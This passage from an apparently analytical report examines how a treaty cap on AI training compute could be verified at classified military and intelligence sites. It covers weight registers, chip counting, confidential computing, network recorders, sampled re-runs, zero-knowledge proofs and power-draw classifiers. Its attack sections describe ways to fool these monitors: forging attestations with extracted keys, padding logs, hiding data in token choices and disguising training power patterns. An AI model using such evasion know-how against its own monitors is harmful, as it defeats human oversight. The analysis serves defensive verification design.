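| Copying to the classified network | Which version it supplied | The model, which it tests for security | The installation, if the agency wants help | The model and its test results | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on secret data | Nothing, unless the agency asks for help | How many chips the agency rents | What the agency shows them | Everything | Nothing |
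| Daily use | Little or nothing | How many chips the agency rents | What the agency shows them | Everything | Nothing |

Cleared staff may see a good deal of the secret work, but American secrecy law forbids them to tell a foreign inspector about it.

Under a training cap, the verifier does not need to monitor daily use, which is inference. It can leave fine-tuning unmonitored only if it stays small, and nothing about the handover ensures that. A classified region with 5,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than half the compute of the original training run. Checks on the commercial side would therefore have to be combined with either a limit on the size of the classified pool or sealed pods.

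### What suppliers see of classified use

The best evidence, from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, suggests that a verifier could not rely on the lab to notice if a customer broke the cap.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, when they got access through Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the same court treated it as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it supplies the model. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for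 prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its two bans on military uses are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic wanted to show that it could not sabotage a military operation, so it had a reason to play down its access. But the Pentagon, which had accused the company of having a back door, had largely backed away from that claim by August. The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic engineers with security clearances. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), only the Pentagon can give those engineers access to a deployed model, and they work under Pentagon supervision.

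A supplier can also lose a customer by asking questions. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, but the Pentagon cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. A company that reported its classified customers to a treaty body would probably fare worse.

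OpenAI expects to be able to check for itself that nobody uses the models it supplies to the Pentagon for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud and with safety software that OpenAI runs, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI published these terms a day after the deal, when it was defending its decision to sign, and the statement describes plans rather than results.

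Even if the OpenAI arrangement works as planned, it would give a verifier little evidence of whether an agency is complying with a training cap. A classifier checks a model's inputs and outputs, so it would not detect the agency training a different model on neighbouring chips. Cloud-only delivery might help more. If OpenAI's staff controlled every copy of its models, the agency could not retrain them without the staff's involvement, but the published terms don't make clear who holds the weights.

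The cloud-only condition also applies to only one contract. Los Alamos ran OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer, and Lehane has urged Congress to provide more computing "available under government control". No cloud company could report on how an agency used such machines.

An "any lawful use" clause gives a supplier even less reason to check what its customer does. The supplier can object only to illegal uses, and exceeding a treaty's training cap might not be illegal until Congress wrote the cap into American law. The planned contract between Anthropic and the NSA omits the clause, and officials told the New York Times that the White House wanted the contract to serve as a model for other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Negotiators could ask for supply contracts to forbid the customer from training a supplied model beyond an agreed limit. The lab would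 still have no way to check compliance, but it would have legal grounds to act if it learned of a breach.

A government can also pressure the lab. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. A verifier should therefore treat a lab's assurances as coming from the prover, and prefer records that the lab cannot change later.

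### Registering a model before it crosses

The verifier could record which weights a training run produced on the commercial side, while it can still check the run. When the lab finishes training, it would compute a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the lab to those exact weights without revealing them. The verifier would store the code with its measurements of the run.

The verifier would then have to confirm that the weights came from that run. Baker and colleagues list this as a basic task of a regime, because a state could otherwise show inspectors one model's training and deliver another model. The lab could save copies of the weights at intervals, and the verifier could rerun a few segments of the training between those copies on trusted machines.

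The parties could also add safety tests before the transfer. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to measure, before deploying a new model on a large scale, how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Testing before the transfer would mean the agency did not have to admit outside testers to a classified site.

The lab would copy the model to the classified network only after registering it. If labs could register models after delivery, a government could train a forbidden model in secret and invent a training record to fit it. The chips on the classified network would attest (issue a signed statement) that the weights they had loaded matched a code in the register. The statement would not have to identify the model or the agency.

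This rule suits the way new versions of Claude reach the Pentagon. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. A check against the register could be one more test. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon cannot rely on models that stay "trapped in amber", so the register would need regular additions.

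The register could reveal when a government customer is about to upgrade, if a lab makes a special version for that customer and registers only that version. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Labs could hide the timing of upgrades by registering every large model they finish, along with many variants that nobody ever uses.

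### Where registration fails

Changing a single weight changes the code. Technicians often convert a model to less precise numbers to make it run faster, and the converted copy would not match the register. The lab can easily solve this by doing the conversion itself and registering each version before delivery.

Fine-tuning on secret data is much harder to accommodate. A strict rule would forbid it, and agencies would object. One compromise would be to use low-rank adaptation, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores what the model learns in a separate, much smaller file. The chips could attest that they were running a registered model with one extra file below an agreed size. That would limit how much an agency could change the model, though even a small file could make the model better at choosing targets.

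Alternatively, the agency could fine-tune the model as it liked and register the result, but the verifier would have no record of how the agency made the new version or how much computing it used. Even a small amount of computing could matter. In little more than a day, 5,000 chips could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1.

The register would not include a model that a government trains entirely on its own machines, because the model would never pass through a monitored data centre. A government that wanted its own large model could train one on public data at a monitored site, register it, and then do limited fine-tuning on secret data. A government that refused would be asking for an exemption for large training runs, which is what a rival would fear.

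Attestation covers only the chips that take part, so an agency could give the verifier correct statements from its declared machines while running an altered copy of the model on others. Even on a declared machine, software might load the registered weights, obtain the signed statement and then change the weights in memory. To prevent this, the attestation would have to cover the program as well as the weights file.

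In China, registration would be easier, but it would probably reveal less. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, so anyone can compute the codes without the company's help. PLA units probably run such models on their own machines, though, so the verifier would have no delivery to check and no cloud company to ask. The verifier would depend entirely on attestation by the PLA's own chips.

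### Counting secret chips by subtraction

A cloud company could help a verifier measure the classified pool without revealing whether the CIA, the navy or a defence contractor rents the chips. Suppose the company owns 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors have counted 1.7 million at its monitored sites. The other 300,000 must be in classified regions, in storage or missing. The verifier can compare that remainder with the agreement's quota.

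The total has to come from outside the company, ideally from a registry that tracks chips from the factory onward. If the company reported its own total, it could leave out 50,000 chips, and the subtraction would not reveal them.

A small percentage error in the total also becomes a much larger one in the remainder. If the figure of 2 million is wrong by 1%, the remainder is wrong by 20,000 chips, or almost 7%. That error would be tolerable under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which 20,000 H100s would need about four years to reach, but not under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which they could reach in about 35 hours.

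A correct remainder shows only how much computing the secret chips could do. All 300,000 of them working together could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 96 days, so the verifier would know that a violation was possible but not whether one had happened.

A rival could also use the subtraction to learn some of what agencies want to hide. If the remainder rose from 300,000 to 340,000 in three months, the rival would know that secret computing was growing and could look for new buildings. If a company had only one secret customer, the remainder would be that customer's exact share. CoreWeave is only now putting its platform into secret facilities, so its first remainder above zero might show the size of its new classified business.

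Governments may not be able to hide the number of chips at classified sites by exempting those sites from reporting. Epoch AI has already traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners. Once the parties declared their commercial sites, a rival could subtract the chips there from the owners' totals and roughly estimate how many were at classified sites, even without a report from the cloud companies.

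The United States could hide more by reporting one remainder for all its cloud providers. This would conceal each company's share and most changes at a single site. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the companies' figures added up to the national one.

The government could also round the figure or publish it late. How much rounding or delay the verifier could accept depends on the cap. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 could hide up to 5,000 chips, which would need almost 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but less than six days to reach 10^24. A six-month delay would conceal a build-up before a war, but it would also be long enough for 300,000 chips to finish a 10^27 FLOP run.

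The rules would have to make one organisation responsible for reporting each chip. A cloud company might run its software on chips that an agency has bought, in a building that a contractor manages. If each assumed that another was reporting the chips, nobody would report them.

No provider's inventory includes Venado, El Capitan or the machines that defence contractors built for themselves. Providers' inventories probably miss much more of China's military computing, so subtraction would expose more of the American pool than of the Chinese one. Washington would probably demand that Beijing declare the PLA's chips directly, but inspectors would have no cloud company's inventory to check that declaration against.

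## Proving a classified workload obeys a rule without disclosing it

Counting classified chips cannot show whether they did forbidden work, so an agency would have to prove to a rival that its computing followed the agreement's rules, without revealing whose calls it intercepts or when it is preparing for war. Weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s.

### Green lights for warheads

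A disarmament treaty may require a state to show that a container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. Measuring the radiation from the container would show which it is, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design.

An information barrier is a measuring system that takes detailed readings and displays only the conclusion. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on one between 1996 and 2002. The host moves a closed container into the system, and detectors measure the neutrons and gamma rays it emits. A computer inside a shielded box compares the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A green or red light comes on for each limit, and the system erases the readings. The three parties never used it in a treaty inspection.

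An inspector had to worry that the box would show green whatever it measured, and the host had to worry that it would store or transmit the readings. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector randomly choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to test whether a warhead is genuine without the detectors ever recording its secret design. The test is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Both sides start with a reference warhead that they accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host secretly preloads one set of neutron detectors for the reference and another for the object being tested. If a genuine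 warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the host preloads that detector with a count of 700. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object, and the two sides fire the same neutron beam at each. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, a number the inspector knew beforehand. A dummy that let 500 neutrons through to the detector preloaded with 700 would bring it to 1,200.

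The host could try to disguise a dummy by preloading a set with 500 instead of 700. But the inspector might assign that set to the reference warhead, which would then show 800. With one dummy and one reference, the trick has an even chance of failing in each test, so it would survive five tests only about 3% of the time. In 2016, researchers used the method to distinguish metal cubes stacked in different patterns.

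A verifier cannot use one data centre as a reference for judging another, because two honest agencies may do completely different work. The verifier would have to check a record of what the chips did against a rule, so the rule has to be one that a machine can apply to that record.

### Rules about quantity and rules about purpose

To apply a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a checking program needs the number of chips each job used, how long it used them, and whether the job changed a model's weights. The content of the data, such as intercepted phone calls, does not affect the result, because the rule limits the amount of computation.

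A state could still cheat by splitting one large run into 100 small jobs, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Each job's record therefore has to include cryptographic commitments to its starting and final weights. The program can then link two jobs when the final commitment of one matches the starting commitment of the other, and add up the FLOP of all linked jobs without anyone outside the agency seeing the weights.

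A ban on using AI to choose artillery targets is a rule about purpose. The same model, reading the same drone footage, can find trucks to shell or trucks to send aid to, so checking compliance requires knowing how the output was used.

Some rules can only be checked with an answer from outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that, in general, nobody can verify such checks in zero knowledge, even with a great deal of extra computing time. To confirm the answer, the verifier has to ask the outside source the same question, and the question may contain the secret. In their example, a drug company that wants to prove a new molecule works has to give the molecule to the partner who repeats the laboratory test.

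The proof allows an exception when the outside source signs each answer, because the verifier can then check the signature instead of asking the source again. For a rule about targeting, the signer would be a person who reads the agency's material and certifies that the material was not used to pick targets. Neither side's officials could fill this role, because the rival would not believe the agency's official and the agency would not give the rival's official access.

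An AI classifier could replace the person, since running one is an ordinary computation whose result can be proved. But the agency's staff could evade it by labeling the targets as delivery addresses. So the methods below could support a training cap at a classified site, and perhaps a limit on the share of chip time spent on training, but they would help little in checking rules about what an army may do with a finished model.

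### Two ways to record what the chips did

Harack and colleagues describe two designs that differ mainly in how the record is created. In both, the prover keeps the full record and the verifier receives only commitments to it.

One design uses confidential computing, a feature that recent Nvidia chips already have. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. The chip encrypts whatever it holds in memory with a temporary key. As the machine starts, it computes a code for each layer of software before running that layer, then signs the list of codes. An outsider who has the source code can build the same software, compute its codes and compare them with the signed list to confirm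 that the machine is running only that program.

Under a treaty, the two states would agree on a recording program before any work began, and the chips would attest that they were running it. For each job, the program would produce cryptographic commitments to the input data, code and results. The prover could keep the details of its software secret, because the commitments would bind it to what it ran without revealing the contents.

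The other design puts the recorder in the network, so it also works with older chips and chips that the verifier doesn't trust. Equipment at the edge of a pod or data centre would copy all the traffic for the prover to store, and would send the verifier a stream of codes. Inspectors would first have to confirm that traffic had no other route in or out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies such a recorder in detail, and its design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Glass splitters in the optical cables give each side its own copy of the traffic. The verifier's processor computes the codes, and the prover watches the line that carries them to make sure nothing else is sent. Another device rewrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message and releases packets on a fixed schedule. When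 it needs random numbers, each side commits to its own choice, both reveal them, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

From here the two designs work the same way. The verifier names the jobs it wants to check. The prover encrypts the full records of those jobs and sends them to a neutral data centre that the parties build, guard and inspect together, preferably in a country close to neither. Chips there decrypt the records in protected memory and recompute the codes. If the prover has swapped in a harmless record, the codes will not match the ones the verifier already holds.

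Next, the verifier's tests run on the true records. The tests can also be secret, so that the prover cannot prepare for them. Both sides receive the verdict, and the facility deletes the data. Harack and colleagues suggest that each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the site. They also suggest that having several such centres in different countries would prevent one host from using its control of a centre to demand concessions from the other parties.

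The report also considers using human assessors when the automatic tests give an unclear answer. An assessor inside the facility would examine the material and send out one bit, meaning yes or no. Since nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, the report suggests banning assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies afterwards and, in extreme cases, having them live in isolation for years. It suggests that the bit could be sent with something as simple as a flag visible from outside the fence.

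### Keeping the test inside the air gap

A cloud company might accept a neutral data centre, but an intelligence agency almost certainly would not. It would have to send the records of its jobs, including intercepted messages and every question its analysts had asked about them, to a building that a rival had helped to design. If the encryption failed once, or the rival copied the encrypted files and decrypted them years later, the agency could not undo the disclosure. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no publicly known method would make such a facility secure, and that no civilian AI data centre today could withstand a capable state's attacks.

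They also describe a lock in which chips could encrypt each newly trained model with a key from each state. The prover could not use its own model until the verifier had approved it and released its key. A defence ministry would welcome this even less, because it would see the lock as another off switch under foreign control.

The same parts can be rearranged to keep the secrets on site. The two states would build a small test cluster together and install it in the agency's compound, behind the same air gap as the main machines. The verifier would use a one-way link to send in a list of jobs to check. The cluster would fetch the records of those jobs from the agency's own store, recompute the codes and apply the rule to them. Once a month, at a fixed time, a signed statement would leave the building, containing the date and one bit indicating whether the site had complied.

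This arrangement resembles the warhead box and has the same weakness. The agency controls the building, the power and the guards, so the cluster might report compliance regardless of what it ran. Seals and random selection would help, as they do with nuclear equipment. But Harack and colleagues point out that an air-gapped facility is hard to monitor, because monitoring requires information to leave it.

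Secret tests would also be at risk, since an agency that opened the cluster could read them and design around them. This matters much less for a training cap than for a rule about a model's abilities, because the cap and the program that adds up FLOP are both public. Only the choice of jobs to check has to be unpredictable. After the agency has committed to its records, the two sides can make that choice together with the method Cankaya and colleagues use for random numbers.

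The agency would have to store the records for as long as the agreement required. If 10,000 chips each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy cluster, the output alone would come to about 7 terabytes a day. The disks would cost little compared with the chips, but the archive would be a serious security risk, because one disloyal employee could find in it everything the agency had asked its models.

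### How many steps to re-run

The verifier can check a sample of the work. Suppose the record divides the site's work into steps, each covering one minute of one chip's time, and 1% of the steps are false. The test cluster picks 300 steps at random and runs them again. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one false step is about 95%. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of the steps are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding one.

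The number of checks does not depend on how much work the site does. A few dozen chips could finish three hundred chip-minutes of checking in a morning, even allowing for slow loading. Some steps would be harder to repeat, because a chip in a large training run works on data from hundreds of other chips, and the record would have to include that data.

But 1% of a large site can be a lot of computing. In a pool of 144,000 H100s, 1% is 1,440 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days at the speed assumed earlier. To have a 95% chance of catching a hidden run that took a full year to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to re-run about 5,500 steps a year. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would have to re-run far fewer.

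An honest agency can fail such a test. Chips add numbers in varying orders and round the results, so the same program may give slightly different answers each time, and hardware sometimes breaks. If 0.1% of honest steps failed to reproduce, a sample of 300 would include at least one failure about 26% of the time. With monthly checks, an honest agency would appear to be cheating roughly three times a year. The parties could allow a few mismatches or re-run a disputed step on other machines before reporting a result, but any such allowance would make cheating somewhat easier.

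Engineers can remove most of the variation between runs of the same training job. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured a slowdown of between 1.6% and 8.2% when they forced a job on eight H100s to give identical results every time. An agency would have to accept that slowdown on all of its machines, because the verifier might pick any step to check.

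Sampling can check only the entries in the record. A state that trained a forbidden model could leave the run out instead of writing a false entry, and then all 300 samples would be genuine. The record therefore has to account for every hour of every chip. In a week, 10,000 chips have 1.68 million chip-hours. If the record covers only 1.5 million of them, the missing 180,000 could supply 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run that used the same gap every week would pass 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks.

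The agency may say that the chips were idle, which is often true. It could fill the idle time with pointless calculations that the verifier can re-run, or let sensors confirm that the chips were drawing little power. A power meter alone would not be enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran.

The agency might also pad its records, logging that a batch of translations took an hour when it took 30 minutes, and train another model in the time left over. The translations are real, so they pass when the test cluster repeats them. To catch this, the cluster also has to time the work, using the same kind of chip with the same settings. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on estimating how fast a given job should run and on detecting programs written to fool a partial re-run.

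### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs would avoid much of this machinery. The agency would compute a proof that its committed records satisfied the rule, and anyone could check it in seconds. Nobody would have to ship the records anywhere or trust a chip maker. The agency would do most of the computation, because a proof is much harder to make than to check.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects current figures from existing systems. The figures come from different machines and security settings, so they show only orders of magnitude.

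| What the proof establishes | Size of model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A model read 2,048 tokens as claimed | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes on one chip |
| A small model wrote a passage of text | 270 million weights | One minute for every 86 tokens |
| A larger model wrote a passage of text | 31 billion weights | One second for every 53 tokens, on one H100 |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning ran as claimed | 13 billion weights | About 4 minutes on one chip |
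| A finished model reaches a stated score on text the auditor picks | 13 billion weights | About 2 minutes on one chip |

The system in the third row, from the company Attestable, is by far the fastest. But a busy chip generates perhaps 2,000 tokens a second, so proving every answer would still take roughly 40 times as many chips as producing it. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

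Sampling greatly reduces the computation these proofs need. If an agency had to prove only 300 randomly chosen fine-tuning steps, at about four minutes each, one chip would finish in under a day. That is practical for a model of 13 billion weights, but DeepSeek-V3 has about 50 times as many.

The proof on the last row cannot support a training cap, because it certifies the quality of the finished model, not how much computing went into it. It otherwise looks like the most efficient option, since the work it requires stays the same however long the training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which introduced it, reports proofs in 41 to 59 seconds for models of just over a billion weights, and an auditor can check one in less than half a second.

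*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives up some secrecy. The prover commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals a few values that the verifier picks. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, while an earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove the same calculation. The revealed material includes some of the model's weights, so an agency would want to do the checking inside the air gap.

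Existing zero-knowledge systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because they work with whole numbers and AI chips use rounded decimals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable for training, where the point is to show what the hardware did. In their plan, the developer commits to the data and the starting weights, and recorders on the network commit to the traffic between machines. The auditor challenges random steps, and only those steps need a proof, which uses the chips' own number formats.

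The plan would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the cost of making the proofs. Baker and colleagues reported an earlier estimate that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The plan would allow a compute cap to be enforced during the run, but it does not yet cover training across several data centres, models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only part of their weights for each token, or the trial-and-reward stage that produced DeepSeek-R1. A state with scattered pods and a DeepSeek model would be likely to use these methods.

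### How a state would attack each design

Confidential computing protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company. As Trask and colleagues explain, the guarantee fails only if the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip conspire. At a classified site, the same government may control both. An American agency could pressure Nvidia, and the PLA could pressure Huawei.

A state may not need the manufacturer's help to forge a workload's records, because it has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academics in the United States showed that a device costing less than $1,000, fitted between a server's processor and its memory, could extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign statements about what they are running. They also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's equivalent system. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the H100's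 protections to resist sophisticated physical attacks. An agency with the right key could train a forbidden model and sign a record showing that it had complied.

Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing two security processors, one designed by each bloc, and accepting a result only when both agree. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. They cite long-standing speculation that the NSA secretly weakened two American encryption standards, which gives China a reason to insist on its own processor. Their design would lock the device if the results differed. At a classified site, the processors could instead report a failed check and leave the chips running.

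The network recorder does not require trust in the AI chips, but it must sit on the only route out of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues list radio leaks, signals on the power line and changes in heat as other routes. The recorder is meant to keep results from leaving the cluster unnoticed, not to prevent a forbidden run. At an intelligence agency, it would therefore have to sit between the chips and the analysts. If it were at the edge of the compound, a forbidden model could serve everyone inside without the recorder capturing the traffic.

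Ordinary answers can also carry hidden data. A model picks each word partly at random, so a cheater can encode data in those choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token would go undetected in a careful re-run. At that rate, 10,000 busy chips could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a model with a trillion weights in about three months. Making the models fully repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

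The agency, for its part, fears that the verdict will leak its secrets. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons noticed this danger in the late 1970s. By his later account, American officials were considering sensors that would tell the Soviet Union how many missile silos were full without revealing which ones. The code that proved each message genuine had room for about 10 hidden bits, enough to identify one silo in 1,000. Digital signatures often include a random number that can also hide a message. To prevent this, the parties could use a signature method that gives the signer no choices, or choose the number jointly.

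The verdict must also arrive at a fixed time, because a delay could carry information. A zero-knowledge proof has room for far more hidden data than a one-bit verdict, since those in *zkLLMPoT* are 17 to 20 megabytes long. In theory they reveal no secrets, but only if the machine that made them followed the protocol. An agency could have the test cluster check the proof inside the compound and release only the result.

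Repeated questions also leak information, though more slowly. Suppose the verifier may ask whether the site used more than a certain number of chip-hours last week, and may choose the number. Ten answers, each halving the range of possible totals, would narrow it from 1.68 million chip-hours to about 1,600, which is enough to spot the surge in computing before an air campaign. If the agreement fixes one question in advance and allows one answer a month, a year of answers can reveal at most 12 bits, and much less if they are nearly always "yes".

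A secret test could leak classified information even if it asked only one question. For example, its code could be written to fail whenever a certain general's name appeared in the records. Trask and colleagues let hidden code call only an approved list of functions that cannot send data out. That blocks a direct leak, but the test's result would still reveal whether the name appeared. Harack and colleagues would have each side run its own checks on the other's hidden code. A classified site would be safer with no hidden code, which is possible for a training cap because the whole test can be public.

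### What exists in late 2026

Several of the components work when the parties cooperate. The closest thing to a trial of the neutral data centre is a test that Trask and colleagues ran with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google did not want to hand over the model, and the testing organisations did not want Google to see their questions. Both sides loaded their material into protected memory on a machine with an H100 chip, approved the code that would run, and received only summary scores. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead of under 5%. A 2024 pilot with Britain's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used a small, public model and five rows of test data.

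The trial was much easier than a treaty check would be. Google owned both the model and the cloud that ran the test, so the testers had to trust it not to conspire with the chip makers. Nobody was trying to break in, and the test examined a finished model, not a record of everything a site had done. Cloud companies have only partly added the technique to their products. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out machines with confidential computing, but customers of its main AI service cannot get a signed statement of which model answered them, and Amazon's service is similar.

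| Part | Most advanced version | What a classified site would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Working devices for warheads | A version for computing records |
| Confidential computing | On sale, and tested with a secret model and secret questions | Protection from a state that owns the machine |
| Network recorder | A design and a software simulation | A working device that attackers have tried to break |
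| Neutral data centre | A design | A host country, a building and a solution to its security problems |
| Sampled re-running | Repeatable training on eight H100s | A record that covers every chip-hour of a mixed site |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training total | A plan with 13 unsolved problems | A prototype |

Ansari likewise finds that, among 20 kinds of hardware control, those a treaty would need most, including proof of training, are the least developed. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by states as an open question.

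Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration recorder in a few months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about three years for a deployable proof of concept, and six to ten years for any scheme that needs new security chips. To cover classified sites sooner, negotiators would have to start with the recorder, sampled re-runs and a jointly built test cluster, and set the cap high enough that a few thousand unexplained chip-hours would not matter.

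## What power use and network traffic can show

A verifier can also try to recognise forbidden work from outside the chips, by measuring the electricity they draw, the heat they give off or the traffic between them. These measurements don't include the agency's data, and the verifier doesn't need an archive of everything the site has computed. But some permitted work looks like training in these measurements, and a rival could learn a good deal about a secret site from them.

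### How training differs from inference

A chip that runs a model passes each batch of text through it once. In training, the chip then does a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the first pass. Finally, it updates the weights. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running a model on it.

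The weight update is the easiest stage of training to recognise, and inference has no such stage. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw briefly dips.

A second pattern appears in large training runs, where the chips all pause at the same time, roughly once a second, to exchange updates. During each pause, their power draw falls by about 30% and traffic between them surges. Chips that answer users' questions usually have no shared rhythm, because the questions arrive at different times.

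Memory and temperature readings also help. Researchers look at how quickly a job fills memory when it starts and how closely memory use follows power. Temperature rises and falls with power, but more slowly.

### Teaching a program to tell them apart

To build a workload classifier, researchers record known jobs running on their own chips, label each recording and let a program find the features that separate the labels. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were of training, 352 were of inference and the rest were of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Each chip's built-in sensors reported nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the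 label.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of half-minute stretches correctly, and did about as well on Nvidia models that were not in its training data. All nine chips came from Nvidia, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on the Huawei chips that the PLA may be adopting.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the stretches that contained no training. If those errors were evenly spread, about 300 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment on a site with 10,000 chips. Training on 300 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months at the speed assumed earlier.

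Rahman and Tajdari's figures hold only if nobody can falsify the sensor readings, and the state that owns the chips could do so. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 published language models and 25 other workloads, five seconds at a time, and tested their classifier on models it had no examples of.

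A treaty body would find it easier to put one meter on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and wrote a program that follows the once-a-second rhythm in power use even when the rhythm drifts.

All three teams also tested their methods against an operator who was trying to hide training, by changing its timing or mixing it with other work:

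| Readings | Test | Result with no attempt to hide | Result when the operator hides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own sensors | Real jobs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% of half-minute stretches correct | 92% correct on average for unfamiliar disguises, 43–87% for the hardest |
| A probe on the power cable | Real jobs on one H200 | 97% of recordings correct | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
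| A meter on the building's supply | Simulated data only | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Best disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

The hardest cases in the first row came from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for their fourth disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the dip during the weight update.

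Hiding a workload usually makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model. A state with plenty of exempt chips might be willing to accept that inefficiency.

Detecting training does not prove that a state has broken the agreement. A cap would allow an agency to fine-tune a model on its own data, and a small permitted job produces the same kind of dip as a forbidden one. Some inference also has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of offline work, such as translating a day's intercepted calls overnight, might set off their detector. Ansari adds that the patterns of training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

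### Recording a signature at the site

A classifier trained elsewhere may fail on a particular site's chips, and an evader can prepare for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code. An inspector would read the program, confirm that it was only running a model, and record the chips' power draw while it ran. This correctly labelled recording would serve as a signature. The inspector would then need only the power readings, and would investigate if they stopped matching the signature closely.

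*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of the idea on one H200 running a small language model. The program had recordings of three permitted activities (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) but no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. On one test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

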